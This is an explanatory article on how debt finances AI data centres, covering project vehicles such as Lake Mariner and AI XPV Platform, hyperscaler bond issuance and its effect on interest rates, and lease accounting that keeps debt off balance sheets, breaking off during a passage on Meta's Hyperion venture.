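# How debt finances AI data centres, and how losses on it could spread

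## Who borrows and who lends to build AI data centres

A data centre is a building full of computers, with the power supply and cooling that keep them running. Those used to train and run AI systems are unusually large and expensive. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a paper for the Brookings Institution, puts the cost of a 200-megawatt campus at roughly $8.2 billion. Such a campus draws about as much electricity as 170,000 American homes. Computing equipment accounts for two thirds of the cost, and the real estate and power connections account for the rest.

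Through 2024 the largest technology companies paid for most of their investment out of their own earnings. Since then they have borrowed heavily, and so have the smaller companies that build data centres for them or rent out chips. The borrowers must repay this debt on fixed dates even if AI earns less than its builders expect. In that case, the losses will depend on who lent to whom and what secures the loans.

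### The borrowers and the lenders

Much of the demand for AI data centres comes from AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop the models. They mostly rent computing power from cloud companies, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes data centres as probably their largest input cost. The largest cloud companies are called hyperscalers, and figures below for "the five hyperscalers" cover Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

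Specialist compute providers, also called neoclouds, are younger companies, such as CoreWeave, that rent out AI chips and usually borrow against those chips. Developers construct the buildings. Their main contribution is a site that already has a large power connection and permits, which can take years to obtain.

Among the lenders, banks make loans and usually insist on being among the first to be repaid. Insurers buy bonds with their customers' premiums, and pension funds buy them with workers' contributions. Pension funds also invest in private-credit funds. Private credit, a newer part of the market, consists of loans that investment funds and insurers make outside the banks and the public bond markets. According to *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, the central banks' own bank), a private-credit fund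 typically locks in its investors' money for four to eight years, negotiates each loan directly with the borrower and keeps the loan until it is repaid. Such funds managed around $100 billion in 2010 and more than $2.2 trillion by the start of 2026.

Lenders sort these borrowers by credit rating. A rating of BBB- or higher (Baa3 on Moody's scale) is investment grade, and anything lower is speculative grade, or junk. The five hyperscalers are investment grade. OpenAI and Anthropic had no public rating in March 2026. In an earlier draft of the Brookings paper that month, Van Nieuwerburgh wrote that such labs in effect rent the hyperscalers' creditworthiness along with their computers.

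### Following one dollar

A pension fund may give workers' contributions to a private-credit manager to lend, and some of that money could end up at Lake Mariner, a site under construction for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces the financing of Lake Mariner and four other sites being built for Anthropic. TeraWulf is developing Lake Mariner, but project companies that it sponsors owe the debt, $3.2 billion at 7.75 percent interest. Each project company is a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company set up to own one asset or project and carry the debt raised for it. Lenders to the vehicle have a claim on the building and its rent without having to compete with TeraWulf's other creditors, but they usually have little claim on anything else the sponsor owns.

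The vehicle spends the dollar on construction. As each building is finished, Fluidstack, a specialist compute provider, starts paying rent under a lease with an initial ten-year term and supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Anthropic's customers then pay Anthropic, Anthropic pays Fluidstack, Fluidstack pays the vehicle, and the vehicle pays interest and principal to its lenders, until the pension fund has its dollar back with a return. Google, which gains when Anthropic uses more Google-designed chips, has promised the lenders some support if Fluidstack stops paying.

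A second vehicle, AI XPV Platform, pays for the chips. Investors led by the asset manager Apollo's funds have committed $34.5 billion to it. It is buying more than a gigawatt of Google's chips, already mounted in racks, and leasing them to Anthropic for five years. The investors release the money in about sixteen stages as the racks arrive, so the debt never far exceeds the value of the equipment backing it.

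The most direct way to finance a data centre with debt is to lend to a hyperscaler. For example, an insurer buys a bond from Microsoft, which builds a data centre and repays the insurer from all its earnings, including those from unrelated products. If the data centre turns out to be a mistake, Microsoft's shareholders lose money, but the insurer very probably still gets repaid. By contrast, the lenders at Lake Mariner depend on one tenant, that tenant's one customer and Google's promise.

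Stefan Hepp, who teaches at the University of Chicago's business school, points out in Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* (August 2026) that a long-term agreement to buy computing power is a backlog of orders for the provider, evidence of future cash for the lender and a spending commitment for the customer. All three depend on the customer's ability to pay.

### The terms of the debt

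A loan is a contract between a borrower and one lender or a small group of lenders. A bond is a debt cut into identical pieces that investors can trade. An insurer that buys $1,000 of a five-year bond that pays 5 percent interest a year receives $50 each year and gets its $1,000 back at the end of the five years. The date of that final payment is the bond's maturity.

Large borrowers usually repay a loan by taking out a new one, rather than from savings. This is called refinancing, and refinancing risk is the danger that they cannot get a new loan when the old one falls due. The risk arises whenever a loan is shorter than the lease whose rent is meant to repay it. The average private loan to an AI company lasts 4.7 years, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. With a ten-year lease like Fluidstack's, a loan of that length would fall due before half the rent had come in.

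Collateral is property that a lender may take and sell if the borrower stops paying. For AI XPV Platform, the collateral is the racks of chips. The chips are weaker security than a house or an office block because, as Hepp notes, faster versions replace AI chips every two or three years and nobody yet knows what a used one is worth.

Seniority is the order in which a borrower repays its lenders when it has too little money to repay them all. AI XPV Platform's debt is split into layers, or tranches, with two senior ones of $6 billion and $24 billion and a junior one of $4.5 billion. If Anthropic defaulted with the whole amount outstanding and the racks sold for $31 billion, the senior investors would recover their $30 billion. The junior investors would share the remaining $1 billion and lose $3.5 billion. If the racks sold for only $25 billion, the junior investors would lose everything and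 the senior investors would be $5 billion short. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has agreed to make up that shortfall.

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that borrowing covers around 70 to 80 percent of the cost of data-centre buildings and their power supply. The owners normally hold the first-loss position, which means they absorb losses before anyone else. If the owners put in $25 and the lenders $75, and the building later sells for $60, the owners lose all of their $25 and the lenders lose $15.

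Investors who are behind others in line for repayment demand more interest. The spread is the extra yield that a borrower pays over a government bond of similar maturity. On the $6 billion tranche, it is one percentage point over US Treasury bonds. The $24 billion tranche pays 5.75 percent in total, and the junior tranche pays 8.5 percent. Broadcom's promise covers only the senior tranches, whose investors are also repaid first. The gap of 2.75 points reflects both advantages, so it is an upper limit on what the promise is worth, as Epoch AI says.

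Lenders can also protect themselves by buying a credit default swap, a contract that pays out if a named borrower defaults. The holder of $10 million of Oracle bonds might pay $150,000 a year for one. The price of a new contract would rise if investors became more worried about Oracle, so it is a useful gauge of perceived risk. The BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) found that swap prices for the hyperscalers had risen by March 2026 as their borrowing grew, most of all for those with lower credit ratings.

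These terms also show that AI labs can now borrow a limited amount on their own credit. Anthropic had less than $9 billion of annualised revenue when it announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, and most of the debt that followed depends on support from Broadcom or Google. That fits Van Nieuwerburgh's remark about rented creditworthiness. But investors lent $4.5 billion, about an eighth of the deal, without Broadcom's support. They charged a junior lender's rate of 8.5 percent and relied only on Anthropic's payments and the leftover value of the chips. Those payments looked safer by May 2026, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $47 billion.

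### From cash flow to debt

For years the hyperscalers' operating cash flow, the cash their business brings in before they invest any of it, was more than they could use. Their capital spending, the money that goes into buildings and equipment, then rose sharply. The five companies spent about $97 billion in 2020. Hepp puts the 2025 total at approximately $380 billion and Van Nieuwerburgh puts it at more than $400 billion, and both expect it to about double in 2026. At more than $800 billion, capital spending would exceed the five companies' combined operating cash flow for the first time.

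The squeeze began before that line was crossed. In January 2026 Aldasoro and colleagues observed that the hyperscalers' free cash flow had fallen below their capital spending. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital spending, so the comparison can be rewritten:

operating cash flow − capital spending < capital spending

operating cash flow < 2 × capital spending

Investment was taking more than half of the cash that came in. Companies use what is left to pay dividends and buy back shares, and a company that wants to keep doing both while its investment doubles will start to borrow well before the cash runs out. Hepp judged that none of the five companies was in financial difficulty in August 2026.

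Companies borrowed to build data centres even though investors were paying high prices for technology shares. The BIS economists argue that selling new shares would have been slow and expensive. AI share prices swing widely, companies can sell stock on good terms only for short periods, and new shares dilute the existing owners, which is a poor bargain when the money goes into long-lived physical assets. Debt spreads the cost over the years in which the asset earns. This argument is convincing for buildings but less so for chips, which make up most of the cost and may be out of date in three years.

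Banks and bond investors will not finance every project, because a half-built data centre may wait years for electricity or have only one tenant. Private-credit funds can tailor loan terms to these risks, close deals faster and renegotiate more easily when plans slip. Their outstanding loans to AI-related companies grew from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, nearly 8 percent of all private credit, and Aldasoro and colleagues project $300–600 billion by 2030. The typical fund's exposure was still small, at about 5 percent of its lending.

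The BIS bulletin finds that AI-related loans pay almost the same spread as other private loans, 6.2 percentage points against 6.1, even though they are much bigger, averaging $169 million against $90 million. The difference in spreads remains insignificant after allowing for the loan's size, length and security and the kind of borrower. Lenders seem to see AI companies as ordinary risks, while shareholders have priced in extraordinary profits. The bulletin concludes that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating future cash flows.

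The warning is fair, but a lender can sensibly regard a company as an average risk while shareholders pay a high price for a small chance of enormous gains, because the lender never receives more than interest and principal. The bulletin's loan data also cover every borrower that the data firm PitchBook files under artificial intelligence, "big data" or cloud technology, and many of those are probably software companies that will never build a data centre. The average spread across all of them is therefore a poor guide to the price of a loan to a developer with one tenant.

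The bulletin put spending on data centres and chip factories at about 1 percent of US GDP by mid-2025, similar to the shale-oil boom of the 2010s and half the rise in technology investment during the dot-com years. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that spending will average 3.6 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than America spent on its railroads at their height. His figure is higher because it assumes that developers will complete 183 gigawatts of planned capacity by 2032, while the bulletin counts only what companies had spent by mid-2025. Shortages of power or chips may well stop developers from building all of that capacity, but if they do build it, they will borrow much more than they have so far.

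### How much debt there is

The Federal Reserve first looked closely at this borrowing in its Financial Stability Report of 13 November 2026. It counted more than $680 billion of new debt tied to "advanced computing" in 2026 up to October, against $130 billion in all of 2023 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Fed's first close look at AI buildout finds $3 trillion of commitments*). Such debt made up less than 6 percent of the investment-grade bonds that non-financial companies issued in 2023 and about 31 percent in 2026. An insurer that bought a representative slice of those new bonds in 2026 therefore put nearly a third of the money into advanced computing, even if it had no view on AI. Technology companies with investment-grade ratings issued most of the new advanced-computing debt, according to *美联储重磅报告* (Fan Zhijing, 2026), a summary of the Fed's report for the Chinese outlet Yicai.

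The Fed also estimated that more than $1.1 trillion of debt tied to advanced computing and sold on open markets was outstanding in October. This total excludes private loans, which the Fed says make the full amount hard to measure. It also excludes leases that have not yet begun, purchase contracts and guarantees, which come to more than $3 trillion at seven large technology companies before discounting future payments to their present value. The Fed report covers information up to 28 October, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026).

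In 2025 the bank Morgan Stanley projected that private credit would supply about $800 billion for the hyperscalers' additional computing needs from 2025 to 2028, structured finance $150 billion and corporate debt $200 billion, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's summary. By the middle of 2026 the five hyperscalers had already issued more than $240 billion of bonds, on Hepp's figures. Some of that money surely went to other purposes, but the public bond market has plainly supplied far more of the funding than Morgan Stanley projected.

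Hepp divides the debt by channel:

| Channel | Debt outstanding, August 2026 | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler bonds | about $520 billion | The whole company's earnings, with no collateral |
| Project and data-centre finance | about $250 billion | One facility and its tenant's contracted payments |
| Private credit | about $200 billion (Hepp's own estimate) | Varies from loan to loan |
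| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | about $60 billion | Pooled or packaged payments, such as rents |
| Borrowing by specialist compute providers | about $35 billion | Chips and other assets |

The private-credit figure is the least certain. It matches the BIS economists' number, but theirs covers a wider set of companies at an earlier date, so the match is only weak evidence that the figure is right. The last row is easy to confuse with the $34.5 billion that investors committed to AI XPV Platform, a separate arrangement for an AI lab. The table leaves out the support that chip makers give their own customers, because Hepp found no reliable way to measure it. In September 2025, for example, Nvidia agreed, in a $6.3 billion deal, to buy any data-centre capacity that CoreWeave fails to sell up to early 2032.

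The five rows add up to about $1.07 trillion. This is close to the Fed's $1.1 trillion only by coincidence, because Hepp includes private loans and the Fed doesn't. The Fed counts nearly twice as much public debt as Hepp, probably because its figure covers two more months of heavy issuance and more borrowers than Hepp's five hyperscalers.

Adding the Fed's $680 billion to either total would be a worse mistake. It is the amount that companies raised over a period of months, whereas the table shows the debt that existed on one date, which already includes much of what companies raised earlier in the year. Also, a company that sells a $10 billion bond to pay off an old one of the same size raises $10 billion without increasing its debt.

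The size of a channel is also a poor guide to where losses would fall, since the largest, hyperscaler bonds, is the safest. In Hepp's analysis, the first-loss and junior claims are held mainly by private-credit funds, specialised AI-infrastructure funds and insurers owned by private-equity firms. The funds' own investors are mainly pension plans and endowments. Banks mostly hold senior claims, which is a large part of why Hepp's stress test, with credit losses of $60–140 billion, does not end in a repeat of 2008. But banks also provide funding lines to the special-purpose vehicles, and the BIS lists refinancing trouble at those vehicles among the ways a shock could spread.

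## Corporate bonds issued by the cloud companies

Someone who buys an Amazon bond has a claim on the whole of Amazon, not on one data centre. The bond is unsecured, and in a bankruptcy its holders would rank ahead of shareholders and equally with other unsecured creditors, but secured lenders would have first claim on their collateral.

Bondholders have no say in how a company spends the money they lend. Amazon, for example, raised a record sum in March 2026 partly to buy a stake in OpenAI, according to IFR's *Amazon makes market history with largest corporate bond sale ever* (2026). Investment-grade bonds also rarely limit later borrowing, so each new sale can add creditors with an equal claim on the same earnings.

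### Why the bonds run for decades

By late May 2026, the hyperscalers had sold 13 percent of the year's new ten-year investment-grade dollar bonds, but more than 30 percent of the 30-year ones, according to Lotfi Karoui's *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield* (2026), a note for the bond manager PIMCO. In February, Alphabet sold a £1 billion bond that matures in 100 years.

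A long bond spares the company from refinancing while it is still building. Its fixed rate also keeps profits steady, because a data centre's income does not rise and fall with interest rates (De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, in *How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates*). The companies can also afford the interest. TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve* compares borrowing costs of 5.5 to 7 percent with an average return on invested capital of 17.75 percent over 20 years, and concludes that these borrowers care little about what they pay to borrow. That comparison makes the new borrowing look better than it is, since much of the 20-year average comes from software and advertising businesses that needed far less capital than data centres do.

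De Vere and colleagues note that companies commonly depreciate data centre buildings and other physical infrastructure over 10 to 15 years or more, and the chips over five or six. A 40-year bond will therefore outlast several generations of the equipment that makes up most of the cost, so TwentyFour is only partly right to call 30- to 50-year debt a natural match for long-lived data centres. Hyperscalers can borrow for so long because their lenders rely on the company for repayment, not on the equipment, and because insurers and pension funds, which owe money decades ahead, want safe bonds of similar length. J.P. Morgan Asset Management considers this demand deep in Europe but narrower in the United States, which helps to explain why Alphabet sold its 100-year bond in sterling.

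### How fast issuance has grown

The five hyperscalers sold an average of $28 billion of US corporate bonds a year from 2020 to 2024 and about $121 billion in 2025, according to LPL's *AI's New Frontier*. The Bank of England, which also counts SpaceX as a hyperscaler, expects the group's AI-related issuance to exceed $305 billion in 2026. That would be more than double the 2025 figure and around 8 percent of all investment-grade corporate issuance worldwide (Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026)).

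The fund manager Vanguard puts the five companies' share of US investment-grade bond issuance at 11 percent in the first seven months of 2026, up from 2 percent in 2024, according to Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*. The Fed's 31 percent figure includes many more borrowers and excludes banks and other financial firms, which sold about 38 percent of investment-grade bonds in 2025.

Amazon has borrowed the most. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Matt Brill (2026), who runs investment-grade credit at the fund manager Invesco, reports that the company sold $63 billion of bonds in dollars and about $36 billion in other currencies in the year to late November. Alphabet sold $45 billion in dollars and about $35 billion in other currencies, Meta and Oracle sold $25 billion each, and Microsoft sold none. The total is about $229 billion, which is less than Hepp had already counted by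 the middle of the year. Brill leaves out money raised through special-purpose vehicles, which may explain the difference.

The borrowing will probably continue for at least another year. Brill expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to reach a low of about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive again by 2029. BNP Paribas forecasts that hyperscalers will issue about $400 billion of bonds in 2027 (TNW's *BNP says AI borrowing will end the credit bull market*).

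### Three sales by Amazon

In March 2026 Amazon sold $37 billion of bonds in 11 tranches, or batches, which rank equally for repayment but have different maturities, from two to 50 years. The 50-year bond paid 1.3 percentage points more than US Treasuries, and investors placed about $126 billion of orders, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon Raises $37B From US Bond Sale That Could Hit $50B*. The next day Amazon sold €14.5 billion more. The two sales totalled $53.8 billion, according to IFR, and beat the record of $49 billion that Verizon had held since 2013.

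In June Amazon borrowed C$14 billion, about $10 billion, in the largest corporate bond sale in Canadian history. The bonds mature between 2029 and 2056, and the shortest paid 0.4 percentage points more than Canadian government debt (Tech Newsday's *Amazon sets record with C$14 billion Canadian bond sale* (2026)). Alphabet had set the previous record, C$8.5 billion, a month earlier.

Amazon returned to the dollar bond market on 7 July to borrow $25 billion. Its three-year bond paid 0.4 percentage points over Treasuries and its ten-year bond 0.8 (Investing.com's *Amazon secures $25 billion for AI buildout as bond demand cools*), while the 40-year bond paid about 1.25. Orders reached $62 billion, then fell to roughly $41 billion when the banks running the sale reduced the spread over Treasuries (TNW's *Amazon returns to the bond market for at least $25bn*). Demand had weakened since Amazon's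 March sale, but by less than the drop from 3.4 times the size of the deal in March to 1.6 times in July. The March figure is probably closer to a peak, and July's orders peaked at 2.5 times. The average for US high-grade deals in 2026 was about four times (Transport Topics' *Latest Amazon bond demand cools after March debt sale*).

Amazon told its banks that it did not plan to issue more debt in 2026. Investors had reason to want that assurance, because further bond sales could lower the price of the bonds they had just bought.

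### How supply moves prices

A spread pays investors for the risk of default, but it also has to be high enough to attract a buyer for every bond. An insurer with a $10 billion portfolio, for example, might allow itself to hold no more than 2 percent in any one company. Once it owns $200 million of Amazon bonds, it must stop buying, however safe it thinks Amazon is. To sell more, Amazon then has to attract less keen investors, and the yield that persuades the last buyer sets the price for everyone. Many institutional investors have such limits, according to Metrobank's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market*.

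Investors usually buy a new bond only if it yields a little more than the same company's existing bonds, a difference called the new-issue concession. BNY's *Hyperscaler issuance tests long-end UST demand* found that Nvidia paid a concession of only 0.05 percentage points on long bonds in mid-June, while Amazon in July and Alphabet in August each paid more than 0.2. Alphabet had plenty of orders, so investors were still willing to lend but wanted a better price. Once a new bond yields more, holders of the old ones can sell only at a lower price. Spreads across the hyperscalers widened by 0.06 to 0.15 points on the day of Amazon's July sale, according to Bank of America figures in Fortune (2026).

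The loss from a wider spread depends mostly on maturity. Take a 30-year bond that pays $60 a year and sells for $1,000. Its yield is 6 percent, made up of 5 points for a government bond and a spread of one point. If the spread widens to 1.5 points, buyers will want 6.5 percent, and the bond is worth the sum of its remaining payments discounted at that rate:

60/1.065 + 60/1.065² + … + 60/1.065²⁹ + 1,060/1.065³⁰ ≈ $935

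The holder of Amazon's 30-year bond has lost about $65, more than a year's interest, even though Amazon has missed no payment and may be no more likely to miss one. On a three-year bond with the same coupon, the loss would be about $13. Anyone who keeps the 30-year bond to maturity still receives every dollar promised, but the loss matters to an investor who has to sell early or has borrowed against the bond.

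Index funds can also raise borrowing costs for other companies. A corporate bond index usually weights each company by how much debt it has outstanding, so a fund that tracks the index must buy more bonds from companies that borrow more. If no new money comes in, the fund pays for these purchases by selling other companies' bonds. Technology's share of Bloomberg's US corporate bond index has risen only modestly so far, from 9 percent in 2024 to about 10 percent now, according to LPL. But the new bonds take many years to mature, and they depend on the same AI spending that has driven the stock market. Baynes (2026), in *Economics and markets*, warns that a disappointment in AI could therefore hurt a saver's shares and bonds at the same time, though Treasuries would still offer protection.

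*Big tech, big debt* (Duquerroy, Furtuna and colleagues, 2026) looks for this kind of crowding out in the euro area, where hyperscalers make up slightly over 1 percent of corporate bond indices. It finds that hyperscalers' spreads rose while those of other companies stayed stable. Some European companies reportedly avoided selling bonds on the same day as a hyperscaler. The US market has also absorbed the supply without widespread damage. Brill puts the average investment-grade spread in late November at a little under 0.8 percentage points, which is low.

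It is harder to tell how much of the rise in hyperscalers' own spreads comes from supply and how much from doubts about their credit. Karoui attributes it largely to supply, because spreads have risen most on 30-year bonds, which the companies have sold most heavily. But doubts about AI's future earnings would also raise spreads most on 30-year bonds, because those lenders depend on the earnings for longer than short-term lenders do.

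Torsten Sløk, chief economist at Apollo, argues that credit risk explains the rise in hyperscalers' credit default swap prices. In September he pointed out that swap prices had not risen for banks, which issue more bonds than any other industry (Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market*). If heavy issuance were enough to raise swap prices, banks' prices should have risen too. The comparison is reasonable but not decisive, because banks have issued on that scale for years, while hyperscaler issuance has more than doubled in one year. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) also notes that banks buy swaps on the hyperscalers to stay within their own exposure limits, so more borrowing can push up swap prices even if views on the risk of default haven't changed. Credit risk and heavier borrowing are probably both raising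 prices, and Oracle's weaker credit accounts for some of the rise.

### Does AI borrowing raise everyone's interest rates?

In August 2026 the yield on 30-year US Treasuries reached 5.31 percent, the highest since 2007. Patterson and Mallaby recount in *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested AI companies sell medium-term bonds instead of long ones. Treasury yields influence the interest rates on household mortgages and other companies' debt, so AI borrowing could raise borrowing costs for people who have nothing to do with AI.

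Sløk said in January that the effect of the new corporate bonds would depend on what their buyers would otherwise have bought (Fortune, *As U.S. debt soars past $38 trillion, the flood of corporate bonds*, 2026). If they would have bought Treasuries, government borrowing costs will rise, and if mortgage securities, mortgage rates will rise relative to Treasuries. He did not say which would happen. By August the economist Ed Yardeni was attributing higher Treasury yields to "a classic crowding-out effect" (Fortune, 2026).

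Wall Street forecast that companies would issue about $300 billion of AI-related investment-grade bonds in 2026. De Vere and colleagues estimated that these bonds would carry as much interest-rate risk as $360 billion of ten-year Treasuries, or about an eighth of the interest-rate risk that the Treasury adds through its own sales. Issuance has since exceeded the forecast, so the true share is probably higher.

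The Bank of England is more cautious. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, says that companies investing in AI need more capital, and that this "may be contributing to upward pressure on global real interest rates", meaning rates after inflation. The Bank links this pressure to investment rather than to bond issuance. Amazon would put similar pressure on interest rates if it paid for its data centres by selling Treasuries it already owned. For the same reason, Bessent's request might bring down 30-year yields but would move much of the pressure to shorter maturities.

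Higher yields have several other explanations. War in the Middle East has raised energy prices and inflation, and investors expect central banks to raise policy rates in response. The US government is also borrowing almost $2 trillion a year to cover its deficit. The Bank attributes the rise in British yields mainly to expected policy rates, driven by energy prices and resilient growth. It says that fiscal and political worries mattered more in some other countries, particularly France. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) attributes the rise in long-term yields to inflation and public finances.

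Karoui tried to separate the causes of the 0.51-point rise in ten-year Treasury yields between 27 February, just before the Iran war, and late May. A standard model attributes 0.38 points to expected policy rates and 0.13 to the term premium, the extra yield that investors want for tying up money in a long bond. Crowding out should mainly raise the term premium. Even if AI borrowing had caused all 0.13 points, it would have added only about $520 a year to the interest on a new $400,000 mortgage, assuming that mortgage rates rose by the same amount. However, the figures stop before the summer, when yields rose further and hyperscalers had to pay larger concessions. The split also doesn't fully isolate the effect of AI, because AI investment strengthens the economy and so gives the Fed more reason to raise rates.

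BNY's records of investors' holdings give mixed support to crowding out. In 2026 banks cut their Treasury holdings by 12 percent and increased their investment-grade corporate bonds by 9 percent, which looks like a switch. But pension funds, endowments and similar investors, who are one of the two largest groups holding long Treasuries, sold Treasuries without adding corporate bonds, and investment managers bought Treasuries.

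The clearest sign of crowding out comes from Canada's smaller bond market. Amazon's sale there in June included C$4.75 billion of 30-year bonds, more than the roughly C$3 billion the Canadian government usually auctions at a time. Long Canadian government bonds did much worse than comparable US Treasuries on the day of the sale, according to a fund manager quoted in Wealth Professional's *Tech giant raises $14 billion in Canada's largest corporate bond sale*. Oil prices and global inflation would have affected both countries' bonds, so Amazon's sale probably explains some of the difference. But one day's movement is weak evidence of a lasting effect, and the Treasury market is far bigger, at almost $32 trillion.

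Long-term yields also rose in the euro area, although hyperscalers have borrowed far less in euros and Duquerroy and colleagues saw no sign by August that AI borrowing was responsible. US yields would therefore very likely have risen without AI borrowing. It has probably raised long-term US rates somewhat, though by less than expectations for policy rates have, but nobody has isolated the amount. MSCI expects the effect on Treasuries to weaken as hyperscaler spreads widen, because investors will stop treating hyperscalers' bonds as close substitutes for government debt. BNP Paribas expects a record $3.7 trillion of net new bonds of all kinds in 2027, which would test MSCI's prediction.

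## Leases, joint ventures and guarantees outside the balance sheet

When Amazon sells a bond, it adds the debt to its own balance sheet, the statement of what a company owns and owes. A cloud company can instead rent a data centre from a separate vehicle that borrows the money to build it. The company gets the same computing capacity and pays for it through the rent, but most of the debt stays with the vehicle.

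### How the structure works

Details differ from deal to deal, but the BIS note of March 2026 describes a common pattern:

1. The partners set up a special-purpose vehicle, often a joint venture, to buy or build the data centre.
2. Outside investors, such as an infrastructure fund, supply most of the equity. The cloud company typically takes a minority stake.
3. The vehicle borrows the rest by selling notes, which are a kind of bond, privately to a small number of large investors.
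4. The cloud company signs a lease on the site or a long-term contract for its computing capacity. It may also guarantee the lenders or owners against some losses.
5. When the site opens, the vehicle pays its lenders out of the rent, and its owners keep what is left.

Insurers buy most privately placed investment-grade debt, according to Laura Parrott of the asset manager Nuveen in Global Finance's *The New Power Of Private Credit*. They have a set amount to invest each year regardless of market conditions, which makes them dependable buyers for very large deals.

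Lenders care most about the lease. Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), a briefing from a law firm that worked on several of these deals, says that rating agencies give little or no credit for renewals the tenant can decline. Lenders therefore want either a lease that lasts until the vehicle has repaid its debt or a guarantee that makes up for a shorter one.

Oracle's campus in Michigan has the longer kind of lease. A vehicle there is selling $14 billion of notes, and Oracle guarantees the rent on all four buildings, according to the rating agency KBRA (2026). KBRA rated the notes BBB, partly because the vehicle can repay them without any lease renewals. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana combines four-year leases with a guarantee. Lenders accept both arrangements, but the arrangements appear very differently in the tenant's accounts.

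### What US accounting rules record

A company that controls a vehicle must consolidate it, which means adding all the vehicle's assets and debts to its own balance sheet. Control usually comes from holding most of the votes, but in many data-centre vehicles it depends on contracts instead. Accountants call such a vehicle a variable interest entity.

deepquarry and McKenna (2026), in *Beyond the hype*, quote the test for these entities from a guide by the audit firm EY. A company must consolidate the vehicle if it has both the power to direct the activities that matter most to the vehicle's economic performance and a potentially significant share of its losses or benefits. A company that meets only one of these conditions records its own stake and leaves out the vehicle's debt.

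A tenant that does not consolidate its landlord must still record the lease on its balance sheet, but only once the lease begins, usually when the landlord hands over the finished building. Until then, the tenant discloses it in a footnote as an uncommenced lease. The five hyperscalers had $662 billion of uncommenced leases at the end of 2025, according to the Moody's report *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026). Microsoft's alone have since reached $329 billion, according to 9fin.

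When the lease begins, the tenant records a liability equal to the present value of the rent over the lease term. The term includes a renewal period only if the tenant is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's takes to mean a likelihood above 70 percent. Tenants of ordinary data centres often met that test, but an AI company can more easily argue that it doesn't, because the chips in the building last four to six years. Renewing may mean buying new chips, and few companies can be confident in 2026 that they will want to do that in the 2030s.

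How a company accounts for a guarantee depends on what it covers. Google has promised to support Fluidstack's lease payments at Lake Mariner, and a company normally records a guarantee of another company's lease at fair value from the start. A tenant may also give a residual value guarantee in its own lease, promising to pay the landlord if it leaves and the site is then worth less than an agreed sum. The tenant records a liability for that guarantee only if a payment is "probable".

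Under these tests, a tenant can leave out both the cost of renewing its lease and the cost of leaving. Suppose it thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it will renew. Renewal isn't reasonably certain, so the tenant doesn't record the later rent. It has only a 40 percent chance of leaving, so a payment under the guarantee isn't probable, and it doesn't record that either. But the tenant will have to either renew or leave, and both will be expensive unless the site keeps its value. Moody's considers companies justified in reading the rules this way, but warns that the recorded liability is then unlikely to reflect either outcome.

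Some cloud companies go further and use a synthetic lease, which the tenant treats as a rental in its accounts but as ownership for tax purposes. This limits the liabilities on its balance sheet while letting it deduct the building's depreciation from its taxable income. Jeffrey Shell of the property firm CBRE told Callanan and Seligson for *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* (2025) that hyperscalers were starting to sign such leases. Hyperion has some of the same features, but in announcing the deal Meta called the leases operating leases, the accounting term for ordinary rentals, and did not mention their tax treatment.

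### A worked example

Suppose a tenant pays rent of $1 billion at the end of each year, and its accountants discount the payments at 6 percent. The liability for a four-year lease is:

1/1.06 + 1/1.06² + 1/1.06³ + 1/1.06⁴ ≈ $3.5 billion

For a 20-year lease it is:

1/1.06 + 1/1.06² + … + 1/1.06²⁰ ≈ $11.5 billion

The building and the annual rent are the same, but the shorter lease takes $8 billion off the tenant's balance sheet.

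Suppose the landlord is a vehicle that borrowed $11.5 billion at 6 percent and needs all 20 years of rent to repay it. After four years it still owes $10.1 billion. Few lenders would make that loan against a four-year lease, so the tenant guarantees that the site will be worth at least $10.1 billion if the tenant leaves then. If the site sells for $6 billion, the tenant pays the $4.1 billion shortfall, which has a present value of about $3.3 billion at the start of the lease.

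| What happens after four years | Total cost to the tenant, as a present value at the start |
|---|---|
| It leaves and the site sells for $10.1 billion or more | $3.5 billion |
| It leaves and the site sells for $6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| It leaves and the site is worthless | $11.5 billion |
| It stays for all 20 years | $11.5 billion |

The guarantee can therefore make the tenant responsible for the whole $8 billion again. A tenant that leaves a worthless site after four years pays as much as one that stays for 20. The lenders are repaid in full in every case, as long as the tenant can pay. But the tenant always records $3.5 billion when the lease begins.

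### Meta's Hyperion venture

In October 2025, Meta moved Hyperion, a data-centre campus it was already building, into a joint venture. Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a private-credit firm, own 80 percent of the venture and Meta owns 20 percent, according to Meta's announcement that month. Each side agreed to pay its share of about $27 billion in development costs, which cover the buildings, power, cooling and network connections but not the chips. Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings, and Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion in cash. The venture then paid Meta about $3 billion.

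Lenders supplied most of Blue Owl's share. A company called Beignet Investor sold $27.3 billion of notes, and Blue Owl put in about $3 billion of equity, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Financing the AI Infrastructure Boom: Emerging Litigation Risks in AI Data Centers* (2026). Debt therefore made up about 90 percent of the money raised, above the 70 to 80 percent that Van Nieuwerburgh estimates for data-centre buildings in general.

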